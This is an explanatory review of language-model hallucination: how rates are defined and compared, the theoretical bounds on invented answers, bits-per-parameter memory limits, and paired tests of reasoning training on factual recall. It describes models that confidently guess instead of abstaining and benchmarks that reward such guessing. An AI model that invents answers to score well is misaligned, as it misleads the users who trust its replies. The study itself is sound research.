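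The choice also changes which model looks best. MiniCPM5-2B has the lowest figure by Artificial Analysis's definition and the highest in the last column, because it rarely answers and is usually wrong when it does. Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 are almost equally unreliable when they answer, yet GPT-5's rate is three times as high by Artificial Analysis's definition. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the last column. A developer who plans to have the model call a search engine whenever it lacks an answer needs the third, and *AA-Omniscience* recommends models like Claude 4.5 Haiku for that kind of work.

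Artificial Analysis also tells every model, before each question, that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. OpenAI's SimpleQA questions come without this advice. Because both the instructions and the questions differ, figures from the two tests aren't comparable even after conversion to the same denominator.

Partially correct answers are a smaller complication. They lower Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate because they count in the denominator but not as wrong answers. For example, one AA-Omniscience question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and "25" is graded as partially correct. Claude 4.5 Haiku's right and wrong answers cover about 38% of the questions, but the lowest attempt rate among the 36 models in the original comparison was 42%, so the other 4% or so must have been partially correct. Under grading instructions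 that count incomplete answers as wrong, those would all have counted as hallucinations.

No single score avoids the problem. The test's net score gives 0 to a model that declines every question, and Jackson and colleagues noted that this would have placed such a model fourth out of 36. They considered this a minor flaw because real models answered most of the time. The lowest attempt rate was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. MiniCPM5-2B has since attempted only 29% of the questions.

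### Counting claims in longer answers

The responses discussed so far each contained one answer, which was right, wrong or missing. A biography contains many claims, and a model can add both true and false ones.

Suppose a user asks two models about Halvard Brekke, an invented composer. The first model makes five claims: he was born in Bergen, he was born in 1902, he studied in Leipzig, he taught the violin, and he finished his second string quartet in 1934. Only the last is false, because he finished the quartet in 1931. The second model repeats all five claims and adds ten more about his teachers, his marriage and his later works, and one of the ten is also false.

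| | First biography | Second biography |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5 | 15 |
| True claims | 4 | 13 |
| False claims | 1 | 2 |
| False claims as a share of all claims | 20% | 13% |

The second biography has twice as many false claims as the first, but a smaller share of its claims are false. The second model therefore scores worse on false claims per response and better on the share of claims that are false. The two models score the same on the share of responses with any false claims, since both biographies contain at least one.

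The last of these measures is especially sensitive to length. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, then a response with $n$ claims has at least one false claim with probability $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 40% for 10 claims and 79% for 30. The increase should be less steep in practice because real errors are not independent. For example, a model that confuses two people will get several facts wrong at once. Still, a model that writes longer answers can do much worse on this measure even if each claim is just as reliable.

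OpenAI's remark that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" describes the same effect. Each PersonQA question asks for a single answer, so making more claims there means attempting more questions. In longer answers, it can mean including more detail. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports that, in ChatGPT conversations with browsing, o3 made more correct claims per response than GPT-4o and a slightly lower share of its claims were incorrect, but slightly more of its responses contained a major error.

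### Figures that a fair comparison needs

Results from a short-answer test should report at least the share of all questions that each model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, with partial answers listed separately if the grader recognizes them. Readers can calculate every rate discussed above from those shares. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the other questions the model answered wrongly, and Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate alone gives only an upper limit on the share of all questions answered wrongly.

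The shares are hard to interpret without the test conditions. A comparison should give the exact wording of any instruction to guess or abstain, the reasoning setting, whether the model could search, and the rule for grading partial answers, and it should keep these the same for every model. If a model needs a different prompt, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, its figures belong in a separate table. The comparison should also give the number of questions, which determines how large a difference could arise by chance.

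It also helps to run the test a second time with an instruction to answer every question. This second run comes closer to measuring the model's knowledge than the first, which measures its default behavior. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating a penalty for wrong answers in each question, then varying it. With a penalty of $L$ points for a wrong answer, one point for a right one and none for abstaining, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$. That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. A model with good control over its guessing would decline more questions as the penalty rose, mostly ones it would have got wrong.

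For longer answers, the comparison should include the average number of claims per response, the share of claims that are false, and the share of responses with at least one false claim.

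## Why does a small model lack rare facts, and why does it answer anyway?

A model that invents a birthday doesn't know the date but gives a specific one anyway. These two failures have different causes. A small model can store fewer rare facts, and instructions can't add the missing ones. Whether it guesses or abstains when it lacks a fact depends largely on its training, and developers can change this behavior without adding to the model's knowledge.

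### Facts that no rule can supply

Text contains many regularities that a model can learn once and reuse. A model that has learned how English plurals work can form the plural of a word it has seen only once. Birthdays follow no such pattern. A chemist's nationality, field and prizes may help a model estimate the decade of her birth, but it can't infer the exact day from anything else about her. OpenAI compares this to training an image classifier to name each pet's birthday from its photo, a task on which even the most advanced algorithm would keep making errors.

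Two examples in OpenAI's 2025 preprint on hallucination show the difference between a question a model can work out and one that requires a fact it may lack. When the team asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, spelled out the word in its trace and found the single D, since the question contained everything it needed. The team also asked V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. It has 671 billion parameters, so size alone does not prevent this kind of error.

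Information theory measures such facts in bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. Picking one date out of 365 takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. Picking a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9. General knowledge can narrow the range, for example by ruling out the 1600s for a computing journal, but the model has to store the remaining information.

Whether a model knows a fact also depends on how often the training text states it, and even a famous subject can have obscure facts. A famous bridge's name appears in thousands of texts, but few of them mention when it opened. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on questions at seven levels of obscurity. For subjects with Wikipedia articles in at least 16 languages, the models got 73% of the names right on average but only 47% of the founding years.

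### How many bits a parameter holds

To measure how much a model stores, researchers need to know exactly how much information its training data contain, so they usually generate the data themselves. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Each person's attributes, excluding the name, contain 47.6 bits of information. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models only on these biographies, then used each model's prediction errors to calculate how many bits it must have stored.

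The models tested had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in the training text, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of their shape. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Other experiments give different figures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels in a similar experiment and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. Capacity evidently depends a lot on the data and training method, but in all three cases it grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure is the most relevant to hallucination because they checked that their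 models could answer questions about the stored facts after fine-tuning.

### A rough estimate for two models

DeepSeek's two distilled Llama models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The number of invented biographies each model could hold is its parameter count times the bits per parameter, divided by the 47.6 bits in each biography.

| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
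|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies only, 1,000 repetitions | 2 | 336 million people | 2.9 billion people |
| Biographies only, 100 repetitions | 1 | 168 million people | 1.5 billion people |
| One part biographies to seven parts other text, 100 repetitions | 0.05 | 8 million people | 74 million people |

The last row uses another result from Allen-Zhu and Li. When they mixed the biographies with seven times as much "junk" text, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. (Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2.)

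The first row can't be a realistic estimate of what an 8-billion-parameter model knows. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated that 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks, yet real models of about that size fail most questions about obscure facts. Total capacity is therefore probably not what limits them. The same parameters are also used for grammar, code and reasoning, and the training text may state a minor politician's birthday five times instead of a hundred. The estimate also extends results from models with at most half a billion parameters to models 16 and 140 times as large, and it assumes full-precision parameters. In Allen-Zhu and Li's test, storing each parameter in 4 bits, a common way to fit a model on a cheaper computer, cut capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

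The ratio between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models is more believable than either total. If their training was otherwise the same, the larger one should hold about nine times as many facts. Its test score would not be nine times as high, because each level of obscurity contains many more facts than the one before. Li compared 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that a tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. At that rate, going from 8 to 70 billion would add about 15 points.

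Li's questions probably make this relation look tidier than it is. He sorted them by difficulty using six models of increasing size, and dropped any question that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. But SimpleQA's questions weren't selected this way, and size still accounts for 90% of the variation in scores among the ten open models with published SimpleQA results.

Li also found that newer models recall hardly any more facts than older ones of the same size. Accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. By contrast, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that depend heavily on reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month at a given size. This helps explain how a small reasoning model can match a much larger predecessor at mathematics but recall far fewer facts about people.

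### Why true training text leads to false statements

A model that lacks a fact doesn't have to make one up. Kalai and colleagues explain invented answers in two stages, starting with the initial training on text. They assume this text contains no errors, so the model can't have copied its false statements from it.

They divide plausible statements into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$, with "I don't know" among the valid ones. Then they imagine a test in which half of the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random, and a classifier has to label each as valid or not. Any language model can do this job. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

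$$\text{rate of false statements} \geq 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half the test, so each error has a share of $1/(2|E|)$. If the classifier accepts an error, the model must be generating it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice that share. Rejected true statements also contribute, because if the model gives them too little probability, the remainder goes to other statements, nearly all of which are false.

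That last step requires a weak form of calibration, and $\delta$ measures how far the model departs from it. $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. Initial training tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise the model could predict text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

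For example, suppose a model has never seen a woman's birthday, cannot abstain, and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. Half of the test consists of true dates, so its misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero, and the bound is $2 \times 50\% - 1/364$, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

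To apply this to a whole training set, one needs to know how many facts are missing from it. Kalai and colleagues use an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds a naturalist has caught belong to species caught only once, about a fifth of the next birds will probably belong to new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, the model should invent an answer to at least about 20% of birthday questions. The full result for arbitrary facts, which holds with 99% probability, is

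$$\text{hallucination rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share seen once and $N$ the number of training statements. The corrections matter for small collections. With $s$ at 20% and $\delta$ at zero, a million statements guarantee a rate of only about 8%, while a billion guarantee 19%.

Country capitals appear so often in training data that the bound predicts no errors about them, and models rarely get them wrong. Li found that fewer than 1% of answers about capitals were wrong, compared with 37–47% for questions about years. Repetition may not fully explain the difference, though, since any four-digit number makes a plausible year.

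The bound applies to a model straight after its initial training. OpenAI's preprint gives the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of ordinary text. Later training could move a language model toward this behavior, so the bound doesn't explain why so many still guess afterward.

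### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues' explanation for the second stage is the way developers score models. On most tests a right answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing. If the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing has an expected score of

$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0 = p$$

Abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. A model that picked random dates for 3,650 birthday questions would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, yet would rank above one that abstained on all of them.

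A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, the expected score of a guess is $p - (1 - p)L$. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence $t$, the penalty has to bring this to zero at $p = t$:

$$t - (1 - t)L = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad L = \frac{t}{1 - t}$$

The table applies the formula to a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Confidence needed, $t$ | Penalty, $L$ | Expected score of answering | Better choice |
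|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for 75% as 2. Giving $t$ points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentives, and Kalai and colleagues used that version in their main experiment. They want developers to add the rule to the questions in widely used tests, because a new hallucination test would have little influence alongside all the existing ones that reward guessing.

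"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. On that scale, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points, while an otherwise fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

They also tested how this could affect a developer's choices. Four large models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers rose from 0.05 to 0.28 per question. The other three models also lost accuracy and gained on the penalized score. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a change that prevented many false answers. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the two-answer method improved the scores of all four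 models, even with no penalty.

This supports the claim about incentives, but it doesn't show how much of any model's guessing comes from them. Measuring that would require knowing how developers choose between versions of a model and what they reward in training. Stating a penalty also isn't enough on its own. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the two-answer method, so abstaining every time would have scored higher.

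A small model hallucinates more when it guesses at facts it lacks instead of abstaining. If a model answers every question, it gives a wrong answer for each fact it lacks, so its hallucination rate is 100% minus its accuracy. The gpt-oss models come close to this on SimpleQA, where they rarely abstain.

### Where model size enters the theory

The seen-once bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters have the same floor if they are trained on the same text. The bound therefore can't explain by itself why small models do worse. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model could get almost down to the floor, but it would have to remember nearly every fact it had seen, which a small model is likely unable to do.

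Model size can still matter in the paper's account, through the errors it attributes to "poor models". If even the best model of a given kind misclassifies many statements, every model of that kind must generate many false ones. One example is an older type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has no way to choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", so it gets at least half of such sentences wrong. A smaller network should likewise have a higher minimum error than a larger one, but the paper doesn't estimate how much higher.

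Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, supply the missing term for a simplified case. A learner sees some of a large set of unrelated facts, each with $K$ possible answers, and has to fit them all into a fixed memory. Its error rate is at least

$$c \times \delta^*(r) + (1 - c)\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of facts the learner has seen, $r$ is the memory available per seen fact, and $\delta^*(r)$ is the lowest possible error rate when recalling them. With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes 3.32 bits per fact. If 1,000 seen facts share 640 bits, the learner gets at least 53% of them wrong. With four times the memory, the minimum error rate falls to about 10%. Extra memory does not help with facts the learner never saw, which it gets wrong 90% of the time.

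The minimum holds however the learner uses its memory. If it stored about 193 of the 1,000 facts perfectly in its 640 bits and guessed the rest, it would get about 73% of all 1,000 wrong.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real models by teaching them random facts through an adapter, a small set of added parameters. As they added more facts, Qwen3-8B began to make mistakes even on facts it had been taught, though a larger adapter delayed this. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, recall failed sooner when they rephrased the question. These results are useful evidence that a model can be trained on a fact and still be unable to produce it. They are less direct evidence about model size, because the experiments varied the size of the adapter rather than the size of a model trained from scratch.

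### Can a small model know what it doesn't know?

Guo and Li (2026) argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that limited memory can cause hallucination even without missing facts or bad incentives. In their idealized setting, the model has seen every true fact, all other statements are false, and the model can reject any statement, but it has limited memory for telling true from false. They prove that under the usual training objective, the best use of that memory makes the model confident about all the facts and, unavoidably, some false statements. They found this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on real ISBNs.

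A model needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per fact to accept every true fact and only a share $\varepsilon$ of the false statements. With 4 bits per birthday, it would accept at least 1/16 of the false dates, or about 23 of the 364 for each person. With 10 bits, it would accept about one false date for every three people. These figures are approximate because the formula is exact only when true statements are extremely rare among the plausible ones.

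The model can also make fewer false claims by giving up some true ones. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo et al., 2026) derives a bound for models that recall only part of what they have seen. At 4 bits per fact, a model that recalls only half of the birthdays it has seen could in principle accept about 1/1,000 of false dates instead of 1/16. Xu and colleagues also show that general rules and isolated facts compete for the same memory, and their experiments suggest that this competition affects larger models less.

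OpenAI argues that small models can also avoid hallucinating. For example, a small model with no ability in Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in that language, whereas a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. OpenAI adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

The Māori example is an easy case, because the model can recognize the whole language as unfamiliar. Minor politicians are harder. A small model has stored facts about only some of them, their names look alike, and by Guo and Li's argument it needs memory to keep track of which ones it has facts about. But their result doesn't contradict OpenAI's main point, since a small model can still avoid most false answers if it declines often enough, though it will then also decline some questions it could have answered.

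Small models varied widely in Li's tests in how often they declined to answer. On the three most obscure levels, when Google's smaller Gemma models didn't get a question right, they gave a wrong answer instead of declining 89–97% of the time. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini did so only 3–4% of the time. Li's questions about researchers told models to say so if they didn't know the person, which probably helped them decline. On SimpleQA's plain questions, Kalai and colleagues' results for GPT-5-mini work out to about 25% by the same measure, still far below the Gemma models' rate in Li's tests.

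A model that declines more questions can also give fewer correct answers, as Li's results for two larger models show. At the fifth level of obscurity, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, declined 15%. On the whole test, the newer model's accuracy was 51%, compared with 73% for the older one. Li suspects that Sonnet 4 still knew most of the facts it declined to state, but his test can't rule out that it had lost them.

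## Does model size or reasoning training matter more?

A large difference in size usually has more effect than reasoning training on how many obscure facts a model gets right. Reasoning training usually raises or lowers that score by a few points, although some small models have lost far more on easier questions. Its effect on invented answers is less clear, because most comparisons of models before and after reasoning training count only right answers.

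The most useful evidence comes from studies that test the same model with and without reasoning training. If researchers also test a larger model from the same family both ways, they can compare the effect of training with the effect of size.

### Twelve models with and without reasoning training

Yao and colleagues tested twelve pairs of models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Each pair has a reasoning model and either a base model, which has only had the initial training on text, or an instruct model, also fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and then with reasoning.

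| Route | Reasoning model | Compared with | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B | Same model, reasoning off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
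| Reinforcement learning alone | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Distillation | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
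| Distillation | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Distillation | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Distillation | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models that had both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did better on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. R1 gained 4.7 points on SimpleQA. The other three gained a point or less, which is close to what chance could produce with 4,326 questions. The TriviaQA gains of 2.2 to 4.0 points are less likely to be due to chance, since that test had 17,944 questions.

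With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost about two thirds of its right answers on TriviaQA, where the questions are fairly easy. Lost knowledge may not explain the whole drop. In one example from the paper, DeepMath-Zero repeated a supposed television quotation over and over and never gave an answer, which lowers accuracy without producing a false final answer.

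Distillation had mixed effects on the individual tests, but the average of the two scores fell in all five pairs. The loss was 9.6 points for Llama-8B, 2.0 for Llama-70B and 0.4 for Qwen3-14B.

### Size and training in the same family

The two Llama pairs allow the most direct comparison. Before distillation, the 70B model scored 14.7 points higher than the 8B model on SimpleQA, close to the 15 points that Li's results predict. Distillation lowered the smaller model's score by 3.3 points and the larger model's by 5.0, so the size difference had roughly three to four times the effect of distillation. The distilled 70B model still answered more than twice as many questions correctly as the undistilled 8B model.

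Distillation removed 46% of the 8B model's correct answers on SimpleQA, compared with 23% of the 70B model's. On TriviaQA, the 8B model lost 16.0 points, while the 70B model gained 1.1. The two models were 10.9 points apart before distillation, so for a small model answering questions about better-known facts, distillation can matter more than a ninefold difference in size.

Two other families in the data have the same training route at two sizes. The table gives differences in percentage points.

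| Models and test | Larger size, without reasoning | Larger size, with reasoning | Reasoning, smaller model | Reasoning, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B and 70B, SimpleQA | +14.7 | +13.0 | −3.3 | −5.0 |
| Llama, 8B and 70B, TriviaQA | +10.9 | +28.0 | −16.0 | +1.1 |
| GLM-4, 9B and 32B, SimpleQA | +4.9 | +4.5 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| GLM-4, 9B and 32B, TriviaQA | +19.9 | +20.2 | +2.4 | +2.7 |
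| Qwen2.5, 14B and 32B, SimpleQA | +4.6 | +2.2 | +0.1 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B and 32B, TriviaQA | −0.2 | +4.4 | −5.7 | −1.1 |

Size clearly matters more than reasoning training in the GLM-4 models. In the Qwen2.5 models, which differ in size by a factor of only 2.3, the two effects are about equally large. The answer therefore depends partly on how much the models differ in size. Differences in initial training can also outweigh a moderate difference in size. Before distillation, Llama-3.1-8B got 7.2% of SimpleQA right, while the larger Qwen2.5-14B got only 5.1%.

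### What the twelve pairs leave open

These results measure knowledge more than hallucination. As with o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, accuracy can differ by a few points while invented answers rise or fall by a large amount. Yao and colleagues conclude that models trained by distillation or reinforcement learning alone are "more prone to hallucination", which is a stronger claim than their accuracy figures can support. Their grading model graded unattempted questions separately, so publishing those counts would help show whether these models do hallucinate more.

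The type of comparison model also differs between routes. In the distillation and reinforcement-learning-only groups, the paper labels every comparison model a base model. In the group with both stages, only GLM-4-Z1-32B is compared with a base model. R1 is compared with the instruct version of V3 because the team could not run V3-Base, and GLM-4-Z1-9B is compared with an instruct model because its base model is unreleased.

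Yao and colleagues gave the base models three worked examples to continue from, and put the same examples inside the user's message for the other models. A base model that continues a pattern of questions and answers will probably answer nearly every question. An instruct or reasoning model may decline some questions and miss some it would have guessed correctly. Comparing reasoning models with base models could therefore make distillation look worse than it is.

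Yao and colleagues tested the same Qwen3-32B parameters with reasoning switched on and off, rather than comparing the model before and after reasoning training. The 4.0-point gain on TriviaQA therefore comes from writing a trace (and from slightly different sampling settings), and it doesn't show how the training changed the model's stored knowledge.

Switching reasoning on does not help with every question. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off. For each model, the researchers collected more than 5,600 TriviaQA questions on which accuracy clearly differed between the two modes. They treat reasoning as helpful on some questions and harmful on others. The relative gap between the modes was smaller in the larger model.

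Qwen3-14B also doesn't fit neatly in the distillation group. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning, followed by on-policy distillation from larger Qwen3 models. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own responses and learns to match the teacher's predictions for them, whereas DeepSeek's students only learned to reproduce finished examples. Qwen3-14B had the smallest average loss of the five, but it is unclear whether this extra stage is the reason.

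Even the Llama comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the smaller model is version 3.1 and the larger one is version 3.3. Meta released version 3.3 only as an instruct model, although Yao and colleagues label it a base model. Some of the 14.7 points could therefore come from the newer version or its extra fine-tuning rather than its size. The difference in starting models might also help explain why the 8B model lost so much more on TriviaQA.

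Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, make a broader criticism. The twelve reasoning models differ in training data, rewards and training method all at once, so no single factor can take the credit or the blame. They propose a stricter test. If $\Delta R$ is the change in reasoning ability and $\Delta F$ the change in factual reliability, a harmful trade-off requires

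$$\Delta R > \delta_R \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta F < -\delta_F$$

where $\delta_R$ and $\delta_F$ are the smallest changes that matter, chosen in advance. In a training experiment, both versions must start from the same base model and differ only in the one thing under test. Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources and found none that established such a trade-off. They add that this leaves the question unresolved and does not show that reasoning training is harmless.

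### Why another set of paired tests shows larger losses

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six pairs of models and reported that reasoning training made hallucination much worse. The pairs include distilled Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and the distilled Llama-8B. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct answers for three of the pairs, first without reasoning training and then with it.

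| Pair | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |

The larger distilled Qwen models did better than the 7B one. On TruthfulQA, the 14B model scored 18.2% and the 32B model 19.7%.

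None of the three tests mainly measures recall of rare facts. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, that invite popular misconceptions, and a model fails by repeating them. HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese, some misleading and some testing knowledge. In HaluEval-QA, the model picks the correct answer to a question from two candidates, so it only has to recognize the answer and has no option to abstain.

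The small models' HaluEval-QA scores probably don't measure their knowledge well. Random guessing would score about 50%, but the distilled 7B and 8B models scored 11.6% and 14.6% over 10,000 questions. A model that chose the false answer 88% of the time would have to be good at telling the two answers apart. More likely, many of its responses did not count as valid choices. If the 7B model's valid choices were correct half the time, only about 23% of its responses were valid.

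Formatting could be one reason. Li and Ng's prompts required the final answer to appear between special markers, and a response that omitted them or stopped too early might have counted as wrong. The two small instruct models also scored below 50%, so the problem probably isn't limited to reasoning models.

The 7B pair is also mismatched. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), another comparison of the R1-distilled models, lists Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics, as the counterpart of the 1.5B and 7B students. Li and Ng compared these students with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-Instruct, so some of the loss may have happened before distillation.

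Comparing V3 and R1 is the best way to test whether the two papers really disagree, because both papers include them. R1 is 4.7 points better than V3 on SimpleQA and 7.8 points worse on TruthfulQA. Each model's training was the same in both comparisons, so the opposite results probably come from the questions and the grading. Hu and colleagues cite both papers and describe the effect of complete training pipelines as debated. SimpleQA is the more relevant test for recall of obscure facts. Li and Ng's results are better read as evidence that R1 is more easily misled than V3. That pattern doesn't hold for all reasoning models, since OpenAI's o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on all three of their tests.

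### Rare facts in eight more pairs

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tested eight pairs of instruct and reasoning models, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, on 5,000 questions from PopQA. PopQA consists of short questions about often little-known people, places and works, such as "What genre is Holiday?" When the prompt asked for the answer alone, seven of the eight reasoning models scored 3 to 13 points higher than their instruct partners, while the two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 were practically equal.

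They also tried prompting the model to identify the kind of fact and recall related facts before answering. The table shows the percentage of right answers for the three Qwen3 sizes.

| Model | Instruct, answer only | Reasoning, answer only | Instruct, step by step | Reasoning, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.5 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 23.1 | 28.8 | 30.2 | 31.2 |
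| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 42.9 | 49.4 | 54.1 | 56.7 |

Going from the smallest to the largest model adds 22 to 30 points in each column. Reasoning adds 3 to 7 points when the prompt asks for the answer alone and at most 2.6 with the step-by-step prompt. An instruct model can therefore get most of the benefit of reasoning by writing out what it knows before it answers, but no prompt made the 8B model nearly as good as the 235B one. Going from 8 to 30 billion parameters helps much less, about as much as reasoning does. This may be partly because the 30B model uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

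These are again accuracy figures. They are evidence that reasoning models can recall more, but the same models could also be guessing more often.

The same paper shows how much the choice of comparison model matters. Zhang and colleagues gave four versions of Qwen2.5-32B multiple-choice questions about medical codes, with four options each. The base model got 22.1% right, the R1-distilled model 37.5%, the instruct model 37.9% and a reasoning model from the same series 48.2%. Distillation looks like a gain of 15 points next to the base model and no gain at all next to the instruct model. (Medical codes have a regular structure, in which 57.95 belongs to the group from 57.0 to 57.99, so a model can work towards an answer in a way that it can't with a birthday.)

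### A controlled training experiment

The comparisons so far use finished models, whose developers changed many things at once. Zhang and colleagues also trained models themselves, which comes closer to the matched test that Yu and colleagues ask for. They started with Qwen3-8B and collected PopQA questions that it answered wrongly three times in a row. They trained on 731 of these questions, which were about facts that seemed to be absent from a large collection of training text. They tested on 208 others about facts that appeared often in that text, which the model had probably seen but could not recall.

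The training questions were about directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres, while the test questions were mostly about composers, parents and capitals, so training could not have taught the model the test answers. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test questions from 0% to 10.1%, or 21 of the 208. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised it to only 1.0%, or two questions. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gains were 7.1% from reinforcement learning and 0.6% from supervised fine-tuning.

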